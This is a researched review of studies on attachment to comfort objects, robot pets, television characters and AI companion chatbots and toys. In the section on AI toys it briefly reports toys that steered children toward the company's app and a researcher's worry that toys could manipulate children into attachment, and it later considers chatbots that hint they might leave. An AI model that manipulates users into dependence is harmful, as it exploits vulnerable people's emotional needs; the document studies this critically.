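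Fortuna and colleagues tried to separate the influence of genes from that of upbringing. They asked the mothers of 1,122 pairs of Israeli twins whether each child had, or had ever had, an object that the child found hard to part with and took almost everywhere. A third of the children had had one. When one identical twin had such an object, the other did too in 87% of cases. For non-identical twins the figure was 69% if they were the same sex and 62% if they were not.

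Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary, so the greater similarity of identical twins suggests a genetic influence. But non-identical twins were also more alike than genes alone would explain, which suggests that their shared surroundings had an influence too. The researchers estimated that genes accounted for 48% of the variation and shared surroundings for another 48%. Each mother answered for both of her twins, which may have made them look more alike than they were. Relatives who give one twin a soft toy also usually give one to the other.

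Daycare was part of the surroundings that children in a family shared. Among children who attended for half the day, 27.3% had an attachment object, compared with 35.6% of those who stayed all day. This fits the idea that separation makes a substitute more useful, but daycare hours explained only 2.2% of the effect of shared surroundings. Most of the reasons why attachment objects are more common in some families than in others are still unknown.

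A poor relationship with the mother does not seem to explain why some children have a comfort object. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues observed 66 two-year-olds in the Strange Situation, a procedure of seven short, increasingly stressful episodes in which the mother leaves and comes back. Researchers classify the child's attachment mainly by how the child greets her. A secure child typically goes to her and calms down, while an avoidant one turns away or ignores her. Secure and insecure children were about equally likely to have a comfort object. Secure boys had one more often than insecure boys, and the reverse was true for girls. This pattern could be chance, because there were only about 30 children of each sex and the researchers had not predicted it.

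*Relations between children's attachments to their mothers and to security blankets* (2004) examined whether secure and insecure children use a blanket differently. After the Strange Situation, researchers left 67 toddlers in a new playroom with a stranger and their blanket. Attachment to the blanket was again unrelated to security with the mother. But avoidant children who were attached to a blanket stayed longer than avoidant children who were not, and longer than secure children with or without a blanket attachment. The blanket may have given these avoidant children support that they were not used to seeking from a person.

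This result fits poorly with Winnicott's view that an infant can use the object only while its inner image of a caregiver is alive and good enough. The children who seemed to rely on the blanket most were not those with the easiest relationship with their mothers. But an avoidant toddler still has a mother who looks after them, and Winnicott was thinking of more serious failures of care, so the result does not refute him. There were also probably very few avoidant children in the study. Only about a fifth of the Dutch children were avoidant, and a similar share here would be a dozen or so, split between those with a blanket attachment and those without.

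An adult who keeps other people at a distance might similarly find it easier to turn to a chatbot than to a friend. Staying in the playroom longer was a good outcome for a toddler whose mother would soon be back. It would be less obviously good if the blanket had made it easier for the toddler never to go to her, and a single session could not show whether it had.

### How children give the object up

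Passman and Halonen (1979) provide the classic evidence on how attachment varies with age in *A Developmental Survey of Young Children's Attachments to Inanimate Objects*. They asked the mothers of 690 children, aged from six weeks to just over five years, to rate how attached their child was to pacifiers, blankets and hard objects. At three months, 66% of children had some attachment to a pacifier and 8% to a blanket. Attachment to pacifiers then fell quickly, and after 18 months fewer than 3% of children were attached to one.

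The share of children with at least a mild attachment to a blanket rose from 22% at 15 months to 60% at 18 months and was still 57% at 39 months. It then fell to 40% at four years and 16% at five and a quarter. The share with a strong attachment fell from a peak of 32% to 8%. By the end of the age range, 84% of children were attached to none of the objects in the survey.

Most children thus seem to give up the blanket without anyone weaning them off it, but the survey is limited evidence for this. Passman and Halonen asked about different children at each age, so they saw the fall only in the averages. *Security Objects* also recounts that in the 1970s many adults still thought a blanket was a sign of insecurity and often took it away, sometimes by force. Some of the children in the survey may have lost their blankets this way, and the results don't separate them from children who lost interest.

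Not everyone gives up the object. Live Science's *Even Grown-Ups Need Security Blankets* describes a 1986 study of 230 middle-school students, in which 21% of girls and 12% of boys still used their security object at 13 or 14. These figures are close to the 16% of five-year-olds in the earlier survey who were still attached to a blanket. Perhaps children who keep the object past five tend to keep it for years afterwards, although the two studies may have counted different things. Many more of the teenagers knew where the object was (73% of the girls and 45% of the boys). This fits rather well with Winnicott's idea of a limbo in which the object is neither forgotten nor mourned. *Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation* cites research in which over 30% of adolescents and young adults reported using a comfort object, and calls the evidence on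 whether attachment to the object fades inconclusive.

Keeping the object for longer does not seem to do much harm. Miriam Sherman and colleagues compared 171 children aged 9 to 13 and could not distinguish those with a "blanket habit" from the rest by their adaptability or independence, according to Education Week's *Linus Vindicated* (1981). Mahalski, Silva and Spears (1985) similarly found, in *Children's attachment to soft objects at bedtime, child rearing, and child development*, that younger children in Dunedin, New Zealand, who were attached to an object matured and adjusted like others, and differed only in being more likely to suck a thumb or something else. However, Fortuna and colleagues mention one study that linked strong and persistent childhood attachments to restlessness and impatience in college-age adults.

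Studies that link adult personality to a childhood blanket usually depend on memory, which is unreliable. In 1982, Mahalski asked college students and their mothers whether the student had had a special object as a child, and what it was. In 24% of the pairs they disagreed about whether there had been one, and in another 19% they disagreed about what it was. When Mahalski asked the students again a year later, 18% contradicted their earlier answer. Researchers who want to know how a bond with a chatbot develops should therefore ask people while it is developing, rather than rely on their memory of it afterwards.

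The survey is weak evidence that bonds with chatbots will also fade by themselves. Between two and five, a child learns to talk well, makes friends and starts to get through a morning without a parent, and so gains new ways of doing whatever the blanket did. A 40-year-old who starts talking to a companion chatbot after a divorce has no similar changes due at a particular age. Some people in that position will find new friends and drift away from the chatbot, but because of what happened in their lives, not their age.

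### The duplicate-toy experiment

Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, tested whether children would accept a copy of an object they were attached to. They showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica. The children were less willing to accept a copy of an attachment object than a copy of a favourite toy. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* reports that a quarter refused to let the experimenters copy their special object, and that most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

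The children apparently cared about more than how the object looked or felt, since the machine was supposed to have reproduced both. Hood and Bloom suggest that children think of the object as having an invisible essence. They found a similar pattern with a metal goblet. Six-year-olds valued a copy as much as the original when told the goblet was special because it was made of silver, but valued the original more when told it had belonged to the Queen. Distrust of strange machines wouldn't explain this difference, though it might explain why a child would be reluctant to put a bear they are attached to in one.

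It isn't obvious what counts as the original of a chatbot, because millions of people may use the same language model and the software behind a conversation may run on a different computer every evening. If a companion seems to be a particular individual, that must be mainly because of its name, manner and memories of the user. In a later experiment, reported in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom pretended to copy a live hamster. Children of five and six thought that the copy shared more of the original's physical properties than of its memories.

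If adults think about companions in the same way, a company that replaces a chatbot and keeps only its picture and voice has kept the parts that matter less. It is harder to guess how users would react to a perfect copy with all its memories, because there may be no original they could ask to have back, as a child can with an old bear. The experiment also raises the question of whether users who are upset by an update are reacting to a difference they noticed or to being told that the model is different. Researchers could separate the two by telling some users about a change that had not happened.

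### Observations of children with AI toys

Soft toys containing language models are now on sale, and researchers have begun to watch children play with them. Three recent studies cover ages from early childhood to 11. None included a playroom test or followed children long enough to see whether a bond formed, so they mostly describe children's first encounters with the toys.

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at London children's centres. Some children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. When one five-year-old told it "I love you", it answered with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested they keep the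 fun going. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

A child can give a silent bear any number of imaginary presents without being refused, which supports Sherry Turkle's objection to toys with their own lines. But the talking toy's faults are partly technical. A better model would recognise the word "sad" correctly and thank the child for the present, and children might then become attached to it much more easily. Children also hug ordinary bears, and Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautions that the hugs and declarations of love may reflect no more than vivid imagination.

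Older children were less charmed. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions in October 2025 in which eight children aged 6 to 11 played with Gabbo and two other Curio toys. At first the children treated the toy like a new classmate and asked for its name, birthday and favourite colour. One girl hugged it when it said that its favourite number was seven. She was later disappointed that it had no phone number, which she wanted "So it can talk to us whenever they want".

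The children soon became frustrated with the toys. The toys stopped talking only when told "go to sleep", so they kept going when a boy said "Go to bed". They also lost track of requests, played unwanted songs and directed children to the company's app, which two boys described as "advertising". The children repeated themselves, shouted, shook the toys, banged one on the head and told another that it was under arrest. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that by the end they were calling the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joking about throwing them in the ocean.

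Rough treatment would not have surprised Winnicott, but the infant he describes attacks an object that stays quiet, while these children were trying to silence a toy. A toy that a child can't switch off without an exact password fails Winnicott's first condition, that the child has rights over the object. The children also belonged to a design group whose members are used to criticising technology, and they had less than an hour per session with toys they did not own.

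Dangol warned in UW News that AI toys could flatter children excessively or "manipulate the kids into attachment", but the sessions are not evidence that this happened. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a review of digital media in early childhood, also warns of "pseudo-social relationships" with AI companions, but treats them as an extension of older research on attachment and parasocial bonds. The Cambridge researchers recommend limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them.

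Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *If My Toy Could Talk*, came closest to adding a voice to a familiar object. They asked 76 children aged seven to nine, at five American schools, to choose a toy they knew and design an AI character for it. The character answered in text and speech through a school computer that showed a photograph of the toy, not through the toy itself. Of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could analyse, 41% wanted the toy to help or look after people, for example by doing chores or homework. About 23% wanted companionship or emotional support, and the same share wanted a play partner. The most common rule was that the toy should not be rude or mean.

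Once the toys could talk, about three fifths of the children's messages tested them. Most of these tests concerned who the toy was, what it knew and what it could do. Children also checked whether it remembered what they had told it and what sort of relationship it claimed to have with them. Teachers had set some of the testing as classwork, so the children may have been more sceptical than at home. The children had brought in familiar toys, including a guitar and a tennis ball, but not necessarily the ones they slept with.

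When a toy's answers didn't fit the character they had designed, the children usually corrected it or tried again. Few went back to change its settings, although they could at any time. In practice, a settings page gave them less control than it seemed to offer, as it did for the many adults in the Elon University poll who had customised nothing.

### A playroom for adults

The blanket experiments are hard to apply to adults because the toddlers could not choose to stay at home with the blanket instead. Adults had arranged for the mother to leave and come back, so the blanket only had to help the child with a challenge they would face anyway. An adult with a chatbot can avoid such challenges, and may do so more easily because a pleasant conversation is always available. The experiments show that comfort from an object can lead to exploration, but not that it will when exploring is optional.

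A blanket also takes very little attention, so a child can hold it in one hand and build a tower with the other. A chatbot comforts people mainly through conversation, and it is hard to talk to a chatbot and a stranger at the same time.

Researchers could nevertheless run an adult version. They might invite people who have used the same companion chatbot for months, and people with no such bond, to a party where they know nobody. Beforehand, some would spend ten minutes with their companion, others with an unfamiliar chatbot, with a friend or alone. The researchers would count how many strangers each person talked to. If companions work like blankets, they should help only the people attached to them, and about as much as a friend does. The researchers should then repeat the experiment, but let people keep their phones and make the party optional.

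## Studies of adults with possessions, robot pets and media figures

Adults, unlike the toddlers in the playroom, can choose what to turn to when someone fails them. In *Attachment to objects as compensation for close others' perceived unreliability*, Keefer, Landau and colleagues (2012) tested whether adults turn to their belongings, which can't offer sympathy but are reliably available. Their compensation hypothesis is that people grow more attached to objects when they doubt that those close to them will be there when needed.

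### Belongings as a substitute for unreliable people

In the first of three experiments, reminders that close others had been unreliable increased people's attachment to their belongings, but reminders of unreliable strangers did not. *Attachment to Objects as a Compensatory Strategy* (Keefer, 2011) details an experiment with the same design, in which 99 people online described times when either a stranger or someone close had either helped them or let them down. They then rated statements such as "I worry about losing my belongings". People who had described someone close letting them down averaged 3.16 on the scale, while the other three groups averaged between 2.41 and 2.66. The difference was moderate, at least half a standard deviation, but against two of the three groups it only just reached statistical significance.

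The questionnaire was about "belongings" in general, so nobody knows which objects people had in mind, or whether they were thinking of a particular object. Keefer notes that people who answer on a computer may well think of the computer.

In their second experiment, Keefer and colleagues found that reminders of unreliable people increased attachment to objects through anxiety (worry that others won't be available), not avoidance (a preference for not depending on others). They concluded that people turn to objects when others seem unreliable, rather than when others consistently reject them.

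The thesis gives weaker support for this contrast. In an experiment on 48 people, the reminders increased both anxiety and avoidance. The confidence interval for the estimated effect was 0.02 to 0.50 through anxiety and −0.02 to 0.45 through avoidance. Only the first excludes zero, but the intervals are so similar that the data barely distinguish between the two explanations.

The third experiment actually separated students from a possession. According to Scientific American's *Why We Become So Attached to Our Belongings*, students wrote about their doubts about either their relationships or their own abilities, then handed over their phones until they had finished another writing task. Those who had written about their relationships reported more separation anxiety and finished the task faster, apparently to get the phone back. This held even after the researchers controlled for how useful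 students thought the phone was for social contact. A phone is still an awkward choice of object, because someone worried about a friend has an obvious reason to want it.

### When an object helps people explore

Clinging to an object doesn't show that the object helps. Keefer (2014), in *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base*, tested whether objects make adults more willing to explore, as blankets did for toddlers. In the first of five experiments, 103 students memorised sentences about either dependable relationships or uncertain ones, such as "Jean is worried her boyfriend will leave her". On a sheet of paper in a picture frame, some then wrote the name of a close friend or relative, some an object they wished they owned, and some their own initials. They stood the frame on the desk and rated their interest in new people, ideas and experiences on a seven-point scale.

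Among students who had read about shaky relationships, those with their own initials in the frame averaged 4.89. Those with an object's name averaged 5.41, about the same as those with a person's name (5.49). The object had the opposite effect on students who had read about dependable relationships, who averaged 4.94 with an object's name and 5.50 with their initials. The object seemed to help students whose confidence in others had been shaken and to make the other students a little less adventurous.

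The split was similar in a second experiment, with 208 American adults. Those with high attachment anxiety felt more secure after writing about a desired object than after writing about someone close, and those with low anxiety felt less secure. In the last experiment, students tried on a pair of headphones after reading a review that praised them as either durable or likely to impress other people. Anxious students were more interested in exploring after the durability review, which suggests that they valued dependability in particular.

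These experiments measured participants' intentions a few minutes after a reminder and did not track what they later did. In the first four, the object was something participants did not own, typically a better version of something they had, such as a new car, so they could not have had a long-standing bond with it. The results are better evidence of how thinking about a dependable object affects people than of attachment in the strict sense.

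Keefer and Rothschild (2021), in *Attachment Anxiety Mitigates the Well-Being Costs of Object Attachment*, studied object attachment and well-being in a survey of 394 people and a diary study of 413. People who are more attached to objects generally have poorer well-being, but this link disappeared, and sometimes reversed, among those who were insecure about other people. In the diary study, people also tended to have better well-being than usual when they were more attached to objects than usual.

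So the answer can depend on whether researchers compare different people or the same person at different times. If the same is true of companion chatbots, a survey could find that heavy users are unhappier than light users even though each person feels better on days they use one. The direction of cause in the diary pattern is also unclear, since a good day might make people fonder of their things.

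### Adults who keep a comfort object

Some adults keep an object, often a soft toy, mainly for comfort. The University of Montpellier's *The secret behind the comforting power of teddy bears* reports on a study of nearly 1,000 people aged 3 to 72. The emotional bond with a teddy bear mattered more to its power to comfort than any of the bear's characteristics. This agrees with the playroom experiments, though people may also bond with a bear because it comforts them.

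*Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation* compared 30 Taiwanese students who were attached to a transitional object with 15 who weren't. The groups gave similar answers about how they handle their emotions. Their heart rates and breathing also followed similar patterns before, during and after ten minutes of exam questions meant to cause stress. The students with objects showed no sign of coping worse.

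The researchers also randomly divided the 30 attached students into two groups. All brought their object, but only half could touch it during the five-minute rest after the exam questions. Heart rate variability, which tends to fall under stress, rose from 44 to 60 in the students who could touch the object and from 40 to 44 in the others. But the students who could touch it had started the experiment higher, at 52 against 42, so some of the gap at the end was there from the beginning. The researchers had told everyone about the two groups in advance, and sitting next to a treasured toy without being allowed to touch it could be irritating. No group held an unfamiliar soft toy, so the study can't separate the effect of the bond from the effect of touch.

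Clinical research is less favourable to comfort objects. Much of it concerns borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships and an intense fear of abandonment. *Transitional object use and borderline psychopathology* compared 105 people, including patients with this disorder, other personality disorders or schizophrenia, and healthy volunteers. The borderline group used such objects most, but other people used them too. Kiefer, Neff and colleagues (2017), in *Brain activity to transitional objects in patients with borderline personality disorder*, summarise studies in which hospital patients who kept stuffed animals or similar objects at the bedside were more likely than other inpatients to have a personality disorder. A study outside hospitals also found that people attached to such objects were more likely to meet the criteria for borderline personality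 disorder.

Samples of patients cannot show that the object causes harm. People with asthma carry more inhalers than other people, but inhalers don't cause asthma. Someone who is terrified of abandonment has good reason to want a companion that can't leave, so the disorder could easily lead to the bond rather than result from it. Early neglect might also lead to both. Hospital studies are even harder to interpret because their patients are away from home, possibly frightened, and separated from the people they would otherwise turn to.

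Such samples also give a misleading idea of the typical owner. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 adults, 20 have the disorder. If half of those 20 and a fifth of everyone else keep a stuffed animal, there are 206 owners, 10 of whom have the disorder. The disorder is nearly four times as common among owners as among non-owners, yet about 95% of owners don't have it. A community sample gives a fairer picture of owners but can't show whether the disorder or the bond came first. For that, researchers would have to follow people from before they formed the bond.

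Kiefer and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 16 women with borderline personality disorder to study what such an object means to patients. Photographs of a patient's own treasured stuffed animal produced a stronger response over the front of the head than photographs of other toys did. In 16 healthy women, a favourite stuffed animal produced no such difference. But the researchers had deliberately chosen healthy women who did not use the animal as an attachment figure. The groups therefore differed in their bond with the animal as well as their diagnosis, and healthy women who are attached to a stuffed animal might respond just as the patients did.

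The same caution would apply to reports from clinicians that their most troubled patients talk to a chatbot every night.

### A robot seal with and without its robotics

Ordinary possessions don't respond to their owners, so studying them can't show what responsiveness adds. PARO, a Japanese robot that looks like a baby harp seal, allows a cleaner test because it becomes a soft toy when its robotics are disabled. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, and when active it moves its flippers and tail, opens and closes its eyes, and makes seal noises in response to touch and sound.

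*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a cluster-randomised trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. The researchers randomised whole facilities instead of individual residents, which kept residents in the comparison groups from meeting the robot in the lounge. Residents in nine facilities had a working PARO robotic seal, those in ten had the same seal with its robotics disabled, and those in nine had only their usual care. Sessions with a seal lasted 15 minutes and took place three afternoons a week for ten weeks, without a staff leader.

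In video recordings, residents with the working seal looked at it more and talked more than residents with the disabled one. The working seal also increased pleasure and reduced agitation more than usual care did. But it did not clearly improve mood or agitation more than the disabled seal did, and a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between any of the groups.

The result doesn't prove that responsiveness adds no comfort, because the trial could have missed a small benefit. Whoever scored the videos could also see whether a seal was moving. Residents in the same trial wore motion sensors. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* lists reductions in their step counts with PARO, by day and night, but the trial's researchers considered the sensor evidence inconclusive.

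Many other studies favour PARO. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, counts seven that found significant benefits for well-being. However, without a silent seal for comparison, a study cannot show that the benefits come from the robotics rather than the fur or the change in routine. PARO may also have a limit like the one Passman found for blankets. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology in dementia care, describes a study in which residents with milder impairment and agitation benefited more. That study's researchers advised using PARO only when agitation was low or moderate.

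People with dementia may respond to a robot differently from other adults, and some may take it for a live animal. A chatbot is also far more responsive than PARO, which can't talk about a resident's daughter or remember what happened last Tuesday. Still, the trial shows why a company should not treat time spent with a product as a measure of comfort, because the working seal would have scored far higher if judged on attention alone.

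### Bonds with presenters and characters

Unlike the seal, television and radio figures have language and a personality, but they can't respond to any one viewer. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction* (1956). They wrote about hosts and announcers who looked into the camera and chatted as though to a friend. One of their examples was "Lonesome Gal", a radio programme on which a woman with a sultry voice spoke to each male listener as if he were her sweetheart.

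In Horton and Wohl's account, the performer controls the bond, and the viewer and performer can't develop it together. The viewer can choose among the relationships on offer but can't create a new one. He owes the performer nothing and can leave whenever he likes. Horton and Wohl regarded such bonds as a normal complement to social life, especially for isolated people, and as pathological only when the bonds replaced social life and defied reality.

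In *Social Surrogacy*, Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009) tested the hypothesis that a favourite television programme can give viewers an experience of belonging. In a survey, people said they turned to favourite programmes when they were lonely and felt less lonely while watching. In an experiment, the researchers aroused some participants' need to belong. These participants spent longer than others describing a favourite programme, but not a programme they cared less about.

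Another of their experiments began, like Keefer's, with a threat to a close relationship. Such threats usually lower people's mood and self-esteem and make them feel rejected. Thinking about a favourite programme, but not about another programme, protected people against these effects. In the last study, words related to rejection came to mind less readily after people thought about a favourite programme.

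These experiments fit the compensation hypothesis well, but they share its main weakness. They show that a favourite programme can make a bad moment easier, but the researchers didn't check whether participants later made up with the friend or kept watching instead.

In *Parasocial Break-Up from Favorite Television Characters* (2004), Jonathan Cohen asked 381 Israeli adults how they would react if their favourite character went off the air. People with more intense parasocial relationships expected more distress, and so did people with an anxious attachment style. However, the loss was imaginary, and people often misjudge how they will feel.

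In *When Good Friends Say Goodbye* (2006), Eyal and Cohen studied a real loss, the end of the sitcom *Friends*, by surveying 279 students after the last episode. Lonelier students were more distressed, but the intensity of a student's bond with their favourite character predicted distress better than loneliness or anything else the researchers measured. In *How Do We React When Our Favorite Characters Are Taken Away?* (2011), Lather and Moyer-Gusé studied an interruption, after a strike by Hollywood writers took many programmes off the air in 2007 and 2008. Students with stronger bonds were again more distressed, even though the characters were likely to return.

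Distress at losing a character is one marker of attachment. It doesn't show that the character was a safe haven or a secure base, since people can also be upset when a story they enjoy ends. Viewers of *Friends* could also rewatch the old episodes and find the characters unchanged, whereas people usually can't return to the earlier version of a chatbot after a company alters it.

### Whether such bonds add to human ties or replace them

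In *Loneliness, Parasocial Interaction, and Local Television News Viewing*, Rubin, Perse and Powell (1985) found no link between viewers' loneliness and the strength of their parasocial bonds. If these bonds mainly replaced human company, lonely viewers should have formed the strongest ones. Attachment anxiety seems to be a better predictor than loneliness, and something similar may be true of how people see machines. The Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism* describes research in which attachment anxiety was a better predictor than loneliness of people's tendency to give gadgets human traits. People who had first written about someone close to them did this less than people who had written about an acquaintance.

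This last result suggests that people can have less need for a substitute when they think about a real relationship. Someone may therefore turn to an object or a character for an evening and return to other people once the doubt has passed. Keefer suggested in 2011 that an object might give people the confidence to trust others again, but warned in 2014 that relying on one could deprive partners of chances to support each other. For example, a man who calms down after an argument by watching a favourite programme may find it easier to apologise, or may decide that he no longer needs to.

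The evidence suggests a temporary supplement to human relationships more than a replacement for them, but mainly because the experiments lasted minutes and would have missed a slow replacement. Television and possessions are also limited in how far they can replace a friend, since an episode ends and a coat can't discuss an argument someone has just had. A chatbot can discuss it all night, which takes up some of the time and subject matter that would otherwise have gone to a friend.

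### Predictions for chatbots

Researchers have since asked users directly how their feelings for a chatbot compare with those for possessions, pets and celebrities, but the older studies already provide testable predictions. The compensation hypothesis implies that people will turn to a companion chatbot most when they doubt a particular person. A user should write more on the evening after a friend cancels than on an equally solitary evening when nobody has let them down. If hours spent alone predict use just as well, the chatbot may be relieving boredom.

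Keefer's experiments on exploration also imply that a chatbot will help people who doubt their relationships and do little for those who feel secure, or even make them less adventurous. Winnicott's theory implies nearly the opposite, since he thought a comforting object works only for someone who has a good enough relationship. Both could be right if Keefer's students mostly had dependable people in their lives and only a passing doubt about them. Researchers would then need to distinguish people who are briefly unsure of a good relationship from people who don't have one.

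The effect of an object that talks is harder to predict. Keefer expected that an object that speaks and acts for itself might be less appealing because its user cannot completely control it. It might instead be more appealing because it seems to understand and accept its user, particularly one whom other people have rejected. But if it seems too much like a person, a user who has come to distrust people might distrust it too. A chatbot that sulks or hints that it might leave would then be least reassuring to the anxious users who wanted it most, although they might still find it hardest to stop using it.

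## Surveys and interviews on whether users are attached to chatbots

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users of AI companions show all four markers of attachment. A review led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo concluded that existing studies do not show true attachment. Much of the evidence on both sides is what users say about themselves in interviews, questionnaires and online posts.

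### The case for all four markers

As evidence of proximity maintenance, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app every day for a few minutes to several hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others made it part of lunch or bedtime. These habits fit the marker, but many people also keep a radio on while they work. Stronger evidence would show that users want this particular companion near them and make an effort to get it back.

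De Freitas and colleagues also asked Replika users how close they felt to their companion, to various people in their lives, and to brands and apps they often used. Only a close family member ranked above the companion. But ChatGPT users who were asked similar questions ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship on the list. Kirk and colleagues found that far more people in the United Kingdom use general assistants for companionship than use dedicated apps, so the Replika results may describe a small and unusually committed group. People who tried Replika and found it dull had presumably stopped using it before the survey.

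As evidence of separation distress, De Freitas cites users who grieved after updates changed their companions and Replika users who expected to mourn losing theirs.

The evidence for a safe haven includes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being prompted, that it had stopped them thinking about suicide. In a separate survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The students' accounts are serious evidence that some people turn to a chatbot in severe distress and feel that it helps. They don't show what would have happened without the chatbot, or whether the comfort depended on a bond. A pacifier calmed even infants who were not attached to it, and a kind reply might similarly help a distressed person who had only just started using the app.

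De Freitas calls the evidence for a secure base the most tentative. In the survey of teenagers, 18% had used AI companions to practise social interactions. De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university. However, practising a conversation with a chatbot is only preparation for exploring, and the 18% doesn't show how many teenagers went on to have the conversation with a person. About a third of the teenagers surveyed had chosen an AI companion over a person for a serious conversation, which could be a sign of retreat from other people.

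### Seven features of five kinds of companion

De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that they provoke attachment behaviour especially strongly. He compares five kinds of attachment target on seven features that might intensify attachment or caregiving. The ratings describe typical cases and allow for features that are only partly present. A dash means a feature is generally absent or not central.

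| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the individual | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seems to understand feelings | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Available on demand | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affirms the individual's feelings | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Unlikely to criticise or reject | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
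| Prompts the individual to give care | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only AI companions have all seven features. A friend may understand someone's feelings but be asleep when they call, and a dog is always pleased to see its owner but can't talk with them about their problems.

The number of features doesn't predict the strength of a bond very well, though. A blanket has only one feature, yet in the playroom it comforted toddlers who were attached to it as well as their mothers did. Replika users felt closer to a family member than to their companion and expected to mourn a pet more than their companion, although humans and pets have five features each. Some features may matter far more than others. An apparent inner life may not be necessary, since some attached users in Manoli and colleagues' interviews denied that their chatbot was sentient.

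The table also leaves out practical protection, which is central to Bowlby's theory. A father can pick up his daughter when a dog barks at her, and a critical grandmother who drives through the night to a hospital may be a better attachment figure than a chatbot that never criticises anyone. The table is more useful as a list of things to test. Researchers could make a companion less available or less validating, keep everything else the same, and see whether people's bonds with it weaken.

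### The review of 12 studies

Impram, Szabo and colleagues published their review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. According to Dolan, they covered work from 2010 to 2025 and included 12 original studies, two of them preprints. They separated robots from software and scripted chatbots from those built on language models, since a robot in the room may affect someone differently from text on a phone. Impram told Dolan that the team wanted to examine "what researchers had actually measured" before drawing conclusions from labels such as attachment and addiction.

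For attachment, the reviewers required evidence of the same four markers that De Freitas uses. They did not count liking a chatbot, using it often or sensing a social presence as attachment. For problematic use, they looked for loss of control, use that crowded out other priorities, or use that continued despite real harm. They accepted that people form meaningful connections with chatbots, but concluded that the studies did not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

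The review also has weaknesses. The records of the original database search had not survived, so the team checked each included study against published records, dropped two sources and added a study they had overlooked. They don't claim that the 12 studies are exhaustive. Some of De Freitas's main evidence, including the closeness ratings, appeared in a journal only in 2026, after the period the review covered. The team's conclusion is best read as meaning that attachment has not yet been shown, rather than that users are not attached.

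Other reviews also identify problems with labels. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 51 publications and found that terms such as attachment, reliance and dependence referred to different processes. Yan judged the evidence to be weaker in 16 of the 22 publications that reported original data and moderate in the other six. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes a paper that defines addiction to generative AI partly as *excessive attachment*. A study using that definition would almost certainly find that attachment and addiction are correlated.

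### Where the two sides disagree

De Freitas and the reviewers agree on what the four markers are and draw on some of the same evidence. One of the reviewers' 12 studies was the survey of student Replika users, in which 90% of the students were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. De Freitas treats the survey as evidence of a safe haven, but the reviewers did not think the 12 studies established attachment.

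Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much evidence each marker of attachment requires. De Freitas accepts daily use and a high closeness rating as signs of proximity maintenance, but a stricter researcher could accept the same figures and still doubt that the users are attached.

Whether users count as attached also depends on the definition, because researchers don't all require every marker of attachment. *Human-AI attachment* describes a test under which a person must seek out the AI when upset, feel distress when separated from it and consistently find safety or comfort in it. The person doesn't have to use the AI as a secure base for exploration. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* accepts either a safe haven or a secure base. Some Replika users would probably pass both tests, but there is no good evidence that they would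 pass a test that also required a secure base.

The two sides could also disagree about the facts of the secure base, since whether a chatbot leads attached users to take on more in the rest of their lives doesn't depend on definitions. De Freitas cites no study that compares what attached users do with and without their companion. For now, it seems reasonable to say that a chatbot serves as a safe haven for some people, mostly users of dedicated apps, and to leave open whether it is also a secure base.

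### Questionnaires about attachment to AI

Fan Yang and colleagues at Waseda University in Japan built a questionnaire to measure people's attachment to AI. Cosmos' *Is your chatbot your friend?* reports that they ran two pilot studies and then a formal one, which they published in *Current Psychology*. They adapted the two dimensions that psychologists use for attachment between people, anxiety and avoidance. According to Neuroscience News' *How Humans Emotionally Bond With AI*, people high in anxiety towards AI seek emotional reassurance from it, while people high in avoidance prefer to keep their distance.

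The scale describes how someone relates to AI, but it can't establish that they are attached to it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and never thinks about it otherwise might score low on both dimensions, and so look secure, because they have no bond with it. A high avoidance score could reflect a general discomfort with closeness or a sensible reluctance to share private details, such as those about one's marriage, with a company.

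Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed the 15-item AI Attachment Scale in five studies with 1,259 people. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* lists its three dimensions as emotional closeness, social substitution (using AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (thinking that the AI deserves moral consideration). Because social substitution counts towards the total score, researchers can't use that score to find out whether attachment leads people to replace human contact. They would have to analyse emotional closeness separately.

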